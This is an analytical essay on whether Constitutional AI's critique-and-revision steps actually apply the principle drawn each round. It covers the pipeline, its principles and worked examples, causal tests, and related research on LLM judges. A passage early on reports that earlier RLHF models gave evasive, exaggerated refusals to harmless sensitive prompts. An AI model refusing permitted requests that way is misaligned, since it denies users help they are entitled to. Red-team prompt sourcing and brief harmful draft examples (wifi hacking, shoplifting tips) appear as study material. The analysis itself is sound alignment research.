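# Whether Critique and Revision Steps in Constitutional AI Apply the Cited Principle

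## How does the critique-and-revision stage work?

Constitutional AI is a method for training a language model to avoid harmful answers with very little human labelling. Researchers at Anthropic introduced it in December 2022. They wrote a short list of principles in plain English, which they called a constitution, and had a model use it to judge and improve its own answers. In the first stage, the model drafts an answer to a hostile prompt, critiques the draft under one of the principles, and writes a revised answer. The researchers then train a new model on the revisions.

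In *Constitutional AI*, the paper that introduced the method, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) read samples from their largest model and found that the critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, but the revisions were still generally less harmful than the drafts. So the model may be improving its answers for some reason other than the one it writes down, and we can't assume that the principle shapes the critique and the critique shapes the revision. Whether they do depends partly on what text the model receives at each step, how the principles are worded, and which outputs are used as training data.

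### Why Anthropic built it

The standard way to train an assistant in 2022 was reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, and researchers use the comparisons to train a preference model, which scores answers. They then train the assistant by trial and error to write answers that score higher. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, April 2022) reported that, at an earlier stage of the project, many models trained this way gave the same exaggerated reply to anything remotely sensitive. For example, they might recommend therapy to a user who expressed any displeasure at all.

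The April team attributed much of the problem to how it had collected its data. Crowdworkers tried to provoke harmful replies from the model, saw two replies at each turn, and picked the more harmful one. This worked well for exploring bad behaviour but gave the models almost no good replies to imitate. A model could probably get a very good harmlessness score by saying "I can't answer that", and beyond the first turn of a conversation the models never learned how to give a sophisticated reply to a harmful request. The team wanted what it informally called a "hostage negotiator", a model that explains why a request is harmful and perhaps tries to talk the person out of it.

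Bai, Kadavath and colleagues developed Constitutional AI partly to get rid of evasive answers. They also wanted to test whether AI systems could help supervise other AI systems, and to avoid collecting new human labels every time the training objective changed. Finally, they wanted to state the objective in a page or two of principles that anyone could read, because nobody can take in tens of thousands of preference labels and summarise their combined effect. They kept using human labels for helpfulness and used written principles in their place only for harmlessness.

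### Where the stage sits

Critique and revision make up the first of two training stages, a supervised stage in which the model learns by imitating example answers. In the reinforcement learning stage that follows, the resulting model writes pairs of answers to harmful prompts, and another model uses a principle from a separate list of sixteen to pick the better answer in each pair. Those choices, mixed with human comparisons for helpfulness, are used to train a preference model, whose scores serve as the reward.

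Bai and colleagues gave the supervised stage the fairly modest job of bringing the model's answers roughly in line with the intended behavior, so that reinforcement learning needs less exploration and can finish sooner. Lambert notes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that Constitutional AI is known largely for its preference stage.

In January 2026 Anthropic replaced its list of standalone principles with a long document that explains the reasons behind the behaviour it wants, and said its training approach had "evolved significantly" since 2023. Claude models now use that document to produce several kinds of training data, including answers in line with its values and rankings of possible answers. The announcement does not describe the training step by step, so the 2022 pipeline cannot be assumed to describe how Anthropic trains Claude today.

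### One round, step by step

A single model writes the drafts, the critiques and the revisions. It is a helpful-only model: Anthropic had trained it on human feedback to follow instructions, and had not trained it to avoid harm. This suits the purpose twice over, because such a model readily produces bad drafts and also does as it is told when the instruction is to criticise them. A round goes like this:

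1. The researchers give the model a red-team prompt, a conversation in which someone tries to bait it into harmful content. In the paper's short example, a user asks for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi.
2. The model writes a draft. Here it cheerfully agrees and names an app for the job (the app is fictitious).
3. The researchers append a critique request to the conversation. In this case it is an instruction to identify specific ways in which the last reply was harmful, unethical, racist, sexist, toxic, dangerous or illegal. The model responds that hacking someone's wifi invades their privacy and may be against the law.
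4. They append a revision request, an instruction to rewrite the reply without any such content. The model now advises strongly against the hack, on the grounds that it invades the neighbour's privacy and could land the user in legal trouble.
5. They attach the revision to the original prompt, as if it had been the answer all along.

The prompt and revision have the same format as the original prompt and draft, so the researchers can repeat the critique and revision with the revised response in place of the draft. They ran four rounds per prompt and drew a new principle at random for each round.

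Lambert puts this in symbols. Call the prompt $x$, the draft $y^0$ and the constitution $\mathcal{C}$. In each round the researchers draw a principle $c_i$ from $\mathcal{C}$ and the model turns $y^i$ into $y^{i+1}$, so four rounds give $y^1$ to $y^4$. Lambert's notation has no symbol for the critique. If we add one, $k_i$, and split the principle into its critique request and its revision request, a round consists of two samples from the model $M$:

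$$k_i \sim M(x,\, y^i,\, c_i^{\text{crit}}), \qquad y^{i+1} \sim M(x,\, y^i,\, c_i^{\text{crit}},\, k_i,\, c_i^{\text{rev}})$$

The critique is only one of five inputs to the revision. The model also has the prompt, the draft and both requests, and nothing in the set-up forces it to use $k_i$. A false critique can therefore sit between a bad draft and a good revision without doing any damage. The wifi revision does repeat both points from the critique, privacy and legality, but a competent model could easily have come up with those from the draft and the revision request. (Bai and colleagues also tried skipping the critique, and kept it for their main results partly because it might make the model's reasoning more transparent.)

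### The sixteen principles

Each principle pairs a critique request with a revision request. Bai and colleagues wrote sixteen principles for research purposes, in a way they describe as ad hoc. Most overlap heavily. The wifi principle is typical, and several others differ from it mainly in which adjectives they use and in what order, or in an extra instruction, such as pointing out the human's harmful assumptions.

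A few principles are more specific. For one, the model checks whether the reply contained anything inappropriate for young children, then revises it to be more age-appropriate. Another covers misogyny and gender bias. A third covers help with crimes such as theft, hacking and robbery, and a similar one covers legally questionable or dangerous advice. Unlike the others, one is about warmth. The model has to comment on whether the reply sounds like "a sensitive friend or therapist", then rewrite it so that it does.

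The wording of the critique request matters when judging whether a critique is accurate. Some requests leave open whether the reply is at fault ("discuss whether"). Others presuppose a fault, such as the request in the wifi example for specific ways in which the reply "is" harmful. Four require the strongest argument the model can give against the reply or for improving it. A model that follows such an instruction will object even to a good answer, and can hardly be blamed for overstating the objection.

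None of the sixteen revision requests mentions the critique. Each describes the desired rewrite, usually in much the same terms as the paired critique request, and would make sense without a critique before it. The paired requests do not always match. In one pair, the critique request lists sexism among the faults, but the revision request omits it. In another, the critique request is about whether the human was deliberately baiting the assistant, while the revision request is only to avoid saying anything harmful.

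### The worked examples in the prompt

Early on, the model sometimes wrote a critique where it should have written a revision, or the reverse. Bai and colleagues dealt with this by few-shot prompting, which places worked examples before the real conversation so that the model picks up the pattern. They used five examples, all in the same format. Four are about harm, and the fifth, added for variety, is about overconfident claims in an answer on Mercury's orbit.

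The examples set the format and also show the model what a critique and a revision should look like. All four harm examples use the same general critique request. A model asked to criticise a draft for misogyny, for example, has therefore just read four critiques that answer a different request. This could plausibly lead it to write about harm in general terms, whichever principle was drawn.

In two of the examples, the draft has no faults. In one, the assistant talks a user out of setting fire to his boss's car, and in the other it responds politely to a rant about welfare recipients. Both critiques approve of the draft, and both revisions copy it word for word. Including these examples is sensible because they show the model that it may find no fault even when the critique request presupposes one.

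The other three examples contain a real fault, and in two of them the revision does not do everything the critique called for. In one, a user wants to burn down his house for the insurance money. The critique says, among other things, that the assistant failed to point out the physical dangers. The revised answer apologizes and refuses on the grounds that arson is a serious crime, but does not mention those dangers. In an example about sexual consent, the critique calls for a statement that children can never consent, but the revision does not include one. Only the Mercury revision follows its critique closely. It drops a dubious theorem and a dubious exponent, makes a date less precise and adds a missing cause. Whether or not the researchers intended it, the examples show the model that a revision can be acceptable while ignoring part of the critique.

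### Prompts and random draws

The human-written prompts come from Anthropic's red-teaming work. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes how 324 US crowdworkers tried to get a model to behave badly, mostly in conversations of one to four turns. Ganguli and colleagues released 38,961 of these attacks, about 80% of which came from about 50 workers. Each human turn in a conversation can serve as a prompt, and Bai and colleagues used 42,496 human-written prompts. They generated another 140,335 by showing a pretrained model a few examples, so more than three quarters of the 182,831 red-team prompts were machine-written.

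Four critique-revision pairs for each prompt make 731,324 revisions. The researchers drew the principle for each round independently, so the chance that a given principle comes up at least once in a prompt's four rounds is

$$1 - \left(\tfrac{15}{16}\right)^4 \approx 0.23$$

Any single principle, such as the one about children or the one about misogyny, is never drawn for about 77% of prompts. But if we count nine of the sixteen principles as general requests to do with harm (the line is blurry), at least one of those nine is drawn for about 96% of prompts. Over the whole dataset, each principle is still drawn for around 45,700 rounds.

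The principle is drawn at random, regardless of the prompt. The question about the neighbour's wifi is as likely to be paired with the misogyny principle as with the one that mentions hacking. Many critiques must therefore start from a principle with little or no bearing on the draft, and the model has to write them anyway.

### What goes into training

The researchers train the new model on the prompt and the revision. They drop the critique and the requests for critique and revision, so the training data at this stage doesn't include the constitution or any reasoning about it. A critique can influence the new model only by changing the text of a revision.

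The new model is also different from the one that wrote the revisions. *Constitutional AI* (2022) describes fine-tuning "the original model" in the abstract on Anthropic's page, but the body of the paper specifies a pretrained model, which has learned to predict text but has not been trained as an assistant. Because this model also had to learn to be helpful, the researchers added two ordinary answers from the helpful-only model for each of 135,296 human-written helpfulness prompts, or 270,592 answers in total. They trained the new model for a single pass over the data.

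Bai and colleagues are inconsistent about which revisions they used for fine-tuning. In the overview, they describe fine-tuning on the "final revised responses", and Lambert follows that reading, with only the last revision as the training example. But in the methods section, Bai and colleagues write that they used revisions from all the steps, and they also describe a series of models trained on revisions "up to and including the n-th". These more detailed passages are probably right. Revisions make up about 73% of the training examples if all four are included, and about 40% if only the last one is.

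## What would it mean to apply the principle, and what does a published example show?

Saying that a model applies the principle sounds like one claim, but it is at least four:

- Principle tracking: the critique is about what the given principle asks, and would change if the principle changed.
- Critique accuracy: what the critique says about the draft is true.
- Critique adherence: the revision makes the changes the critique called for.
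- Causal dependence: the revision would have been different if the critique had been different.

Any of these can hold while another fails. Suppose a user tells the model they want to get back at a neighbour because she keeps blocking the drive. In its draft, the model suggests slashing her tyres and jokes that women can't park. The researchers happen to draw the principle about misogyny and gender bias.

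A critique that slashing tyres is a crime would be accurate but unrelated to the principle. If the model instead criticised the draft for telling women not to drive, the critique would track the principle but misrepresent the draft. The revision could still adhere to that false critique, perhaps by adding that women have every right to drive. If the critique correctly identified the parking joke, but the model then removed the tyre-slashing and left the joke in, the critique would be accurate and track the principle, but the revision would not adhere to it.

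A revision's adherence to a critique is also distinct from its causal dependence on it, and either can occur without the other. Suppose the critique identifies the joke and the model replaces the whole answer with a polite refusal. This removes the joke, as the critique called for, but the model might have written the same refusal after a critique about tyres, or after no critique at all. Alternatively, the critique might lead the model to open with an apology to women drivers that repeats the joke. That revision would depend on the critique but not do what it called for.

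### What reading can settle

A careful reader can check accuracy by comparing the critique with the draft, and adherence by comparing the draft with the revision. A transcript can't show causal dependence, because it records only what happened, not what would have happened otherwise. The same limit applies to half of principle tracking. If a model complains about crime whatever the request, its critique will appear to address the principle whenever the researchers draw one about crime. Most of Anthropic's principles are general requests about harm, so a stock complaint about harm would appear to address the principle more than half the time.

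Random sampling makes dependence harder still to see. Bai and colleagues always sampled at temperature 1, which means that the model picks each word at random according to the probabilities it has assigned. Two runs on identical inputs will usually give two different revisions. A difference between two revisions therefore proves nothing, and the claim has to be about probabilities. In the notation used earlier, with $k$ for the critique and $c^{\text{crit}}$ and $c^{\text{rev}}$ for the principle's two requests, the revision depends on the critique if, for some other critique $k'$,

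$$P(y^1 \mid x, y^0, c^{\text{crit}}, k, c^{\text{rev}}) \neq P(y^1 \mid x, y^0, c^{\text{crit}}, k', c^{\text{rev}})$$

Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, scored critiques and revisions separately on writing tasks. A judge model scored each critique without seeing the revision, then scored how well the revision followed it. A benchmark evaluator measured how much the answer had improved. When they replaced a small critic with a larger one and kept the draft and the reviser fixed, the critiques scored higher, but adherence and improvement hardly changed on average. When they gave the same critiques to a larger reviser, both rose substantially. So a better critique needn't produce a better revision, and a good revision may depend more on the reviser's ability than on the critique. The adherence score is still based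 on a finished transcript, so it could be high for the polite refusal in the parking example even if the critique had no effect.

### Two routes and a habit

The principle has two ways of reaching the revision. They show up if we add together all the critiques that the model might have written in the first round:

$$P(y^1 \mid x, y^0, c) = \sum_k P(k \mid x, y^0, c^{\text{crit}})\; P(y^1 \mid x, y^0, c^{\text{crit}}, k, c^{\text{rev}})$$

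The principle can affect the revision through the critique $k$, since the critique request shapes the critique, which then shapes the revision. It can also affect the revision directly, because both requests are in the model's context when it revises, and the revision request restates the principle.

If the critique had no effect on the revision, the last factor would be the same for every $k$, and the sum would reduce to that factor. The principle could still have a large effect on the revision, but only by the direct route.

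The model's existing tendencies are a third influence, and they can operate without the principle. Even a helpful-only model's training data includes plenty of text in which people advise against theft or arson, and its prompt contains worked examples of an assistant doing the same. If it were told only to improve an answer full of burglary tips, it might well produce a refusal. A good revision is therefore weak evidence that the model used the critique, or even the principle.

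Researchers can design the prompts so that the principle cannot influence the revision directly. Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Preferences*, built a training set along the lines of the 2022 method but changed what the model is given when it revises. For the critique, the model gets the principle and the answer, and must return a rationale and a list of required changes. For the revision, it gets the user's request, the answer and the critique, with an instruction to use only the critique. Because this prompt omits the principle, the principle can affect the revision only through the critique. However, the model could still revise out of habit, because the same prompt contains a standing instruction to refuse unsafe requests. The user prompts come from a collection meant to provoke unsafe behaviour, so that instruction alone could account for many of the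 safe revisions.

### Experiments that separate the routes

The simplest experiment is to skip the critique and request the revision directly, as Bai and colleagues did for comparison. If the direct revisions are as harmless as the critiqued ones, the critique isn't needed for harmlessness, though it could still change what the revisions contain. If they are more harmful, the critique might help only by giving the model more text to work through before it answers. Research on chain-of-thought, the step-by-step reasoning a model writes before it answers, offers a control for this. In one test, *The Reliance Hypothesis* (2026) replaces every character of the reasoning with a dot, which removes the content but keeps the length the same.

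A swap test replaces a critique with a different one. As *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023) explains, if altered reasoning leads to a different answer, the model was not ignoring the reasoning. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) covers inserting mistakes and paraphrasing, two alterations that carry over easily to critiques. If a model relies on the plain meaning of a critique, inserting a mistake should change its revision, but paraphrasing should not.

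In practice the alterations are less clean than that. In *The Reliance Hypothesis*, paraphrasing changed the answer in 16% of cases, while adding mistakes changed it in only 8%. Each mistake replaced a single word with its opposite, which left the text's similarity to the original at 0.99 or higher by the measure used. The paraphrases were meant to preserve the meaning, but their median similarity was only 0.68 to 0.82, depending on the language. How often an answer changes depends partly on how much the text was altered. A swap test on critiques therefore needs replacements that resemble the originals in length, tone and topic. It also needs a baseline for how much revisions vary when nothing changes.

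*Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (He, 2026) uses a well-matched swap to study a similar problem, in which AI agents revise their own instructions after a failure. In one experiment, the model had to repair a particular failure using feedback either on that failure or on another in the same category. Feedback on the failure being repaired raised the repair rate by 20 percentage points for one small model, Qwen3-4B. For another, Phi-4-mini, the increase was 7 points and not statistically significant.

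The same work includes a measure that deals rather well with the blanket refusal. Let $\mathcal{F}$ be the set of failures, let $e$ be the one that prompted the revision, and let $Y(t)$ be 1 if the revision repairs failure $t$ and 0 otherwise. Directedness is the average over revisions of

$$d = Y(e) - \bar{Y}(\mathcal{F} \setminus \{e\})$$

where $\bar{Y}$ is the mean over the other failures. For Constitutional AI, $\mathcal{F}$ would be the faults in the draft and $e$ the fault that the critique names. A refusal that sweeps away every fault at once gets $d = 0$, however good it is. Someone who only checked whether the named fault had gone would count it as a success for the critique.

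There is evidence for this worry. He applied the measure to public logs of the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system in which coding agents rewrite their own code after failing a task. Of 145 modifications, 12 repaired the failure that had prompted them, compared with about 16 expected if the choice of failure made no difference. A result of zero on this measure doesn't prove that the feedback was useless, since one edit can remove a cause that all the failures share. A swap test would still be needed to determine whether critiques are useful.

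Swapping the principle and having the model write a new critique under it measures the combined effect of both routes. If the revisions stay the same, either the model is revising by habit, regardless of the principle, or the two principles are too similar to distinguish, which is a real risk with this constitution. If the revisions change, we still don't know which route caused the change.

Researchers can test whether the critique affects the revision by mismatching the two requests. With the parking draft, they could follow a critique of the sexist joke with a revision request that only mentions criminal advice. If the joke disappears more often than it does with no critique, the critique affected the revision. Hugging Face's *Constitutional AI with Open LLMs* (2024), an open recipe for the method, contains an informal mismatch of this kind. It keeps the substance of two of Anthropic's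 critique requests but changes the paired revision requests to call for sarcasm or humour. Nothing in those critique requests is about tone, yet some answers in the resulting dataset sound like a Texas cowboy. The tone must have come from the revision requests or from the worked examples, at least one of which was also sarcastic.

Paul, West and colleagues (2024), in *Making Reasoning Matter*, give the mismatch a general form. They take a question, such as whether Poseidon is similar to the god Vulcan, and a changed version with Neptune in place of Vulcan. They generate reasoning for each, then pair the original question with the reasoning for the changed one, and the other way round. If $Y_{ij}$ is 1 when the model answers correctly given question $i$ and reasoning $j$, the direct and indirect effects are

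$$\text{DE} = \mathbb{E}[Y_{00} - Y_{10}], \qquad \text{IE} = \mathbb{E}[Y_{00} - Y_{01}]$$

In Constitutional AI, $i$ would stand for the principle behind the revision request and $j$ for the principle under which the model wrote the critique. A large indirect effect would mean that the principle affects the revision through the critique. Researchers would have to decide which critique request to leave in the context, because it belongs to both routes. They would also have to choose $Y$ carefully, because a revision has no correct answer to match. A harmlessness score would miss a change from one harmless answer to another, so a more specific measure, such as whether the revision mentions the law, would work better.

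Results from question answering don't tell us how the direct and indirect effects compare in critiques and revisions, so that has to be measured separately. Paul and colleagues found that GPT-4 changed its answer only 30% of the time when they gave it altered reasoning. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) reports both effects for hints planted in questions. The direct effect was typically larger for one kind of hint and the indirect effect for another, and models also differed.

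### Four rounds on stealing groceries

In an appendix, Bai and colleagues print one complete example of four rounds of critique and revision from their 52-billion-parameter model. They chose it to illustrate inaccurate critiques followed by better answers, so it isn't evidence of how common either is. They also don't print which principle they drew in each round, so readers can only infer from the wording whether a critique matches its principle.

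The user asks how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught. In the draft, the model recommends going when the store is busy, taking small things like candy, gum and batteries, and avoiding expensive items with security tags. It also recommends being polite to the staff if caught. The marks in this table are judgements based on the printed text, and those in the last column are little better than guesses.

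| Round | Principle tracking | Critique accuracy | Critique adherence | Causal dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Plausible, but several principles fit | Right in the main, overstated | Yes, as for almost any refusal | No sign either way |
| 2 | Can't tell | Yes | No: finds no fault, but the text changes | A faint hint in the wording |
| 3 | Plausible, but several principles fit | Partly false | Mostly | Fairly likely |
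| 4 | Probable: the principle about children | Overstated | Yes, and the revision goes further | Possible, but the revision request could explain it |

The model's first critique correctly notes that the draft gives practical advice on committing a crime, but it also overreaches. It describes the draft as encouraging the user to steal, though the user had already brought up the idea. It gives the draft some credit for warning against getting caught, though that warning was part of the advice. It also claims that stealing candy and gum can harm lower-income communities and store employees, which is exaggerated for such a small theft. The principle about criminal activities would fit this critique well. Its critique request is for the strongest argument that the reply might encourage crime, which would also explain the exaggeration. But several of the general principles would fit nearly as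 well.

The first revision replaces the whole draft, so everything the critique objected to is gone. The model now strongly advises against theft because it is unethical and illegal, and suggests assistance programs or food banks for someone who can't afford groceries. The critique contains nothing about food banks. Perhaps the model would have added them without the critique, or perhaps they came from the revision request, since one of the sixteen requests includes an instruction to move the conversation in a positive direction. So the biggest improvement of the four rounds is almost no help in deciding whether the critique mattered.

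The second critique calls this answer "perfect" and lists its merits accurately. In the worked examples where a draft has no fault, the revision is an exact copy. Here the model replaces "against the law" with "illegal" and adds that food banks can help cover the cost of groceries. Neither of these small edits makes the answer more harmless. The critique had praised the answer for identifying theft as "unethical and illegal", and the revision now uses those words. The model may have picked up the phrase from its own critique, in which case the revision would depend causally on the critique even though the critique found nothing to change. It could also have taken "illegal" from the revision request, since several of those requests contain the word.

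The critique in round three has the clearest factual error. One of its complaints is that the answer should point out that theft is illegal, which the answer's opening sentence already does. The other two complaints are more reasonable: the answer should mention the harm theft does to society, and it should discourage the user more strongly. (It already "strongly" advises against theft, so whether it needs stronger terms is a matter of taste.) The revision moves "illegal" to the front, adds that theft would harm others and the user, and ends with a plea not to commit a crime.

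This is probably the best evidence in the example that a critique affected the revision. The answer was already harmless, so a request to remove harmful content gave the model no reason to add warnings, and the additions match the problems raised in the critique. But this is only one sample, and in round two the model tinkered with an answer it had already approved. To confirm that the critique caused the additions, we would have to delete it, sample the revision many times, and count how often the same warnings appear.

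In the fourth round, the critique turns to children. The model objects that such a frank discussion of illegality may be too intense for them, and that the answer should simply have said that stealing is wrong. Only one of the sixteen principles mentions children, so the researchers very likely drew that one. The critique seems to have followed that principle even though it didn't apply, since nothing in the user's question suggests that a child asked it. A critique can therefore track its principle and still be wrong about what the answer needs.

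The critique also misdescribes the answer. The "frank discussion" consists only of the word "illegal" and the plea not to commit a crime. The critique also objects to a discussion of legal consequences, but the answer never mentions arrest or any other penalty. Finally, it recommends encouraging the user to seek help from assistance programs, which every version since round one has done.

In the fourth revision, the model follows the critique and removes both the mention of illegality and the plea. It also removes the sentence that advised strongly against theft, which the critique had not faulted, and adds a mild closing line about being ethical and respectful. Most of what the third revision had strengthened is gone, and nothing in the procedure protects earlier improvements. The third revision was probably better for an adult who asked how to shoplift, since the fourth no longer mentions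 the law.

The critique may not have caused the removal of the mention of the law. The paired revision request asks only for a more age-appropriate answer, and a model could easily turn "theft is illegal" into "stealing is wrong" from that instruction alone. Researchers could test this by keeping the revision request and swapping in a critique about something else a child might struggle with, such as long words. If the revised answer still mentioned the law, then the original critique had made the difference.

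### The bank robbers

Zhang (2025), in *Constitution or Collapse?*, repeated the method with Llama 3-8B, a much smaller open model, and printed an exchange that includes the critique and revision requests, so this time the reader can see which principle was used. The user says that robbing a bank must take nerves of steel and asks for the most effective bank robbers who got away with it. The draft response is a list that begins with John Dillinger, a poor fit for the request because federal agents shot him dead in 1934.

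The critique request is to discuss whether the reply contains anything offensive or harmful and, if possible, to point out harmful assumptions in the user's words. According to the model's critique, the reply contains no offensive content, but the question is objectionable because calling robbers "most effective" hints at admiration or even glorification. The critique covers both parts of the request, so it is at least relevant to the principle. Its verdict on the reply seems fair. "Glorification" is a strong word for the question, although the remark about nerves of steel gives it some support.

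The model rewrites the reply anyway. The revision, which Zhang prints only in part, opens with a lecture on the severity of crime and its impact on society. It says that some robbers' schemes worked for a while but that this never justified their actions. The printed portion omits the names. If the rest does too, the model removed the one part of the exchange that its critique had cleared. The lecture does respond to the complaint about glorification, so adherence is mixed. Causal dependence is impossible to judge here, because the revision request separately calls for politely addressing any problematic assumptions, and that instruction could have produced the lecture without the critique. The obvious test would be to swap in a critique that approves of both the question and the reply.

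In both examples, the model's critique identifies no problem with the answer, but the model rewrites it anyway. The 2022 procedure includes a revision request whatever the critique contains, and has no step for accepting a good answer unchanged. In the worked example about Mercury's orbit, the revision request includes an instruction to make no changes if the model's confidence is already appropriate. None of the sixteen principles includes such an instruction.

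Bell, Zhang and colleagues (2026) add the missing step in *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning*. Their model reasons briefly about which principles, if any, a revision could meaningfully improve on, and then outputs either KEEP or REVISE. They discarded some of the KEEP cases so that two thirds of the training examples would involve a revision, to encourage the model to attempt them. Under this rule, the second grocery critique would presumably have ended in KEEP. But a model criticising its own answer can also fail to notice a violation, as Hugging Face's team warns, and a KEEP would then preserve the bad draft. In the 2022 design, the revision request still follows the critique and restates the principle, which gives the model another chance to fix what the critique missed.

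## Do critiques follow the principle they are given?

The best-known evidence on critique quality is a brief assessment by Bai and colleagues, who found that their 52-billion-parameter model's critiques were sometimes reasonable but often inaccurate or overstated. In an appendix, they also describe the critiques as often inaccurate in samples from hand-written prompts designed to elicit harm.

Bai and colleagues describe some critiques as inaccurate or overstated, but they don't report how many samples they read, how many critiques they found wrong, or who did the reading. They also don't separate the two faults, although a model that invents problems is worse than one that exaggerates real ones. Most importantly, they seem to have compared each critique with the draft, not with the principle drawn for it, so their verdict gives almost no evidence of whether critiques follow the principle.

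I would still give the verdict some weight if there is no other evidence, because the researchers had reason to hope that the critiques were good and reported the opposite. They had kept the critiques partly for transparency.

### Requests that presuppose a fault

Some of the inaccuracy probably comes from the critique requests. Ten of the sixteen push the model towards finding something wrong, since six presuppose that the reply is at fault and four ask for the strongest argument against it or for improving it. The other six leave open whether the reply is at fault, with wording such as "discuss whether".

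A few of these are borderline. Two of the six that presuppose a fault soften it to "may be", and another tells the model to identify anything harmful in the reply, which a model could fairly answer with "nothing". If we move those three to the open group, seven of the sixteen still lead the model. One of the open requests is also borderline, because it ends by telling the model to discuss how the assistant should have responded instead, which makes little sense if the response was fine.

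On the wider count, the chance that a prompt draws an open request in all four rounds is only

$$\left(\tfrac{6}{16}\right)^4 \approx 0.02$$

Leading critique requests are a bigger problem in the three later rounds. Bai and colleagues found that the first revision almost always removed most of the harm, so the model is usually criticising an answer that is already fairly harmless. Across 182,831 prompts, about 343,000 of the critiques in those rounds respond to a leading request.

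An exaggerated critique can still follow its principle. If the researchers ask for the strongest argument that a reply was misogynistic, a far-fetched argument about misogyny does what they asked, so the critiques may be "often inaccurate" partly because the model is following the request. The model doesn't always comply, though, and it called the second grocery answer "perfect". Error rates for each request would show how much the wording matters, but Bai and colleagues didn't publish any.

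There is some informal evidence that wording does matter. Menke and Tan (2025), in *How Effective Is Constitutional AI in Small LLMs?*, tried several versions of their prompts on small open models. They found that listing the categories of harm and adding "if necessary" to the instruction about refusals prevented the models from flagging and rewriting harmless answers, but they give no figures.

A different remedy is to check whether a critique is needed. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI also forced their models to criticise perfect answers. But they trained the same models to judge whether an answer has any flaw and whether a critique points out a real one. Researchers could use the first judgement to skip needless critiques and the second to discard bad ones, but the 2022 constitutional method has neither check.

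### Drift towards familiar values

A model can also criticise a draft for something the principle doesn't address. The most direct report of this is in an appendix to *Reflect*, by Bell, Zhang and colleagues (2026). They wanted to compare their method, in which a model checks its answer against a whole constitution, with Self-Refine, an older loop in which a model gives feedback on its answer and then rewrites it.

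When Bell and colleagues ran Self-Refine unmodified, the feedback sometimes concerned values the model had probably already learned in training, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, instead of the constitution they had supplied. As a result, the answers conformed less well to that constitution. They then rewrote the prompts to list the principles, require the model to name the principle behind each problem, and include examples of what satisfies a principle. With these changes, the Self-Refine loop performed well.

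The drift was easy to spot because one of their constitutions was so unusual. Its principles call for things like gentle humour, a historical parallel from outside the West, and advice that considers the next seven generations, so a complaint that an answer isn't harmless enough stands out. The same complaint would stand out under only the narrower principles on Anthropic's list, such as those about children, misogyny or warmth.

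This evidence is thin, though. Bell and colleagues say only that the drift happened "at times", and they give neither a rate nor the model's name. It is also unclear how prominently the constitution featured in the unmodified feedback prompt. If it barely featured, the model had little to go on except its training, and the drift would show its default behavior rather than disregard for a principle it was given. The fix is also weak because a model can name a principle at the top of a complaint and still complain about something else.

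The 2022 model also might not drift in the same direction. It was a helpful-only model, so its most familiar value was helpfulness. If its critiques drifted towards harm in general, the worked examples in its prompt would be a more likely cause.

Critiques may be more likely to drift from vague principles than from specific ones. *C3AI* (2025) fine-tuned models on constitutions and compared their answers with a baseline model's, one principle at a time. For abstract, positively worded principles about ethics, freedoms and rights, a judge preferred the fine-tuned models' answers less than 35% of the time. The models did better on specific prohibitions. The experiment tested answers rather than critiques, but a model that struggles to act on "benefit humanity" probably could not reliably criticise a draft for failing to do so.

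### Running criteria together

A model applying a principle about misogyny might call an insult misogynistic simply because it is nasty, even if it treats men and women alike. Most of the research on this kind of confusion is about language-model judges, which score or compare answers according to stated criteria. All the results in this part of the section come from scoring tasks, and nobody has shown that the error rates carry over to constitutional critiques.

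Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025), in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, review several such findings. Hu and colleagues found that models acting as judges often applied their own interpretation of a criterion instead of the definition in the prompt, and mixed up separate qualities such as fluency and relevance. Feuer and colleagues found similar problems, and also found that judges implicitly treat some criteria as more important than others.

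Larger models may not solve the problem. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, describes a study in which larger reasoning models were more prone to entangling criteria. It also reports evidence that safety judges' verdicts shift with minor changes in a rubric's wording, even when the behaviour being judged stays the same. Several principles in Anthropic's list differ in little but wording, so if a model writes different critiques under two of them, the cause might be the phrasing rather than any difference in what the principles require.

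The other criteria in a prompt can also affect a verdict. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) reports an experiment in which models judged medical answers against a checklist, first one item at a time and then with all the items together. The open model Qwen3-32B gave the same verdict both ways on about 89% of items, but its verdicts matched on every item for only 36% of answers.

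The second figure sounds worse than it is. Each answer has ten items, so if changes are independent, 89% agreement on each item would leave only about 30% of answers unchanged ($0.887^{10} \approx 0.30$). Random variation doesn't explain the changes, since the models agreed with themselves at least 98% of the time when they repeated the same evaluation.

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested more recent models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash, on 5,003 judgements with human labels. Its main conclusions were the same whether the models judged one criterion at a time or a whole rubric at once. The two results are compatible, because individual verdicts can change in both directions without much effect on overall accuracy.

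Anthropic's 2022 method avoids some of this interference because the model sees one principle per round. But a single principle can still list many faults, such as the seven in the wifi example, which range from "harmful" to "illegal". The problem is probably more serious for newer methods, which often supply many principles together.

Psychologists have long studied a similar problem in people, which they call the halo effect: a rater's overall impression colours the scores for separate qualities. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, looked for it in 12 judges from four providers, which scored 2,377 student essays in Portuguese and English. Sunkavalli registered the hypotheses and the analysis before collecting any data. The measure of halo is the average correlation between what is left of a judge's scores on different criteria after a statistical model has accounted for things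 like the essay's quality and the judge's severity. With $m$ criteria and leftovers $r_1, \dots, r_m$, it is

$$h = \frac{2}{m(m-1)} \sum_{i<j} \operatorname{corr}(r_i, r_j)$$

A higher $h$ means that the judge's scores rise and fall together more than the model would predict.

The judges averaged 0.264 on the Portuguese essays, compared with 0.148 for trained human raters on English ones. This narrowly passed the registered threshold for calling the judges worse. But the two groups had scored different essays on different criteria, so Sunkavalli then had the judges score two sets of English essays on the same traits as the human raters.

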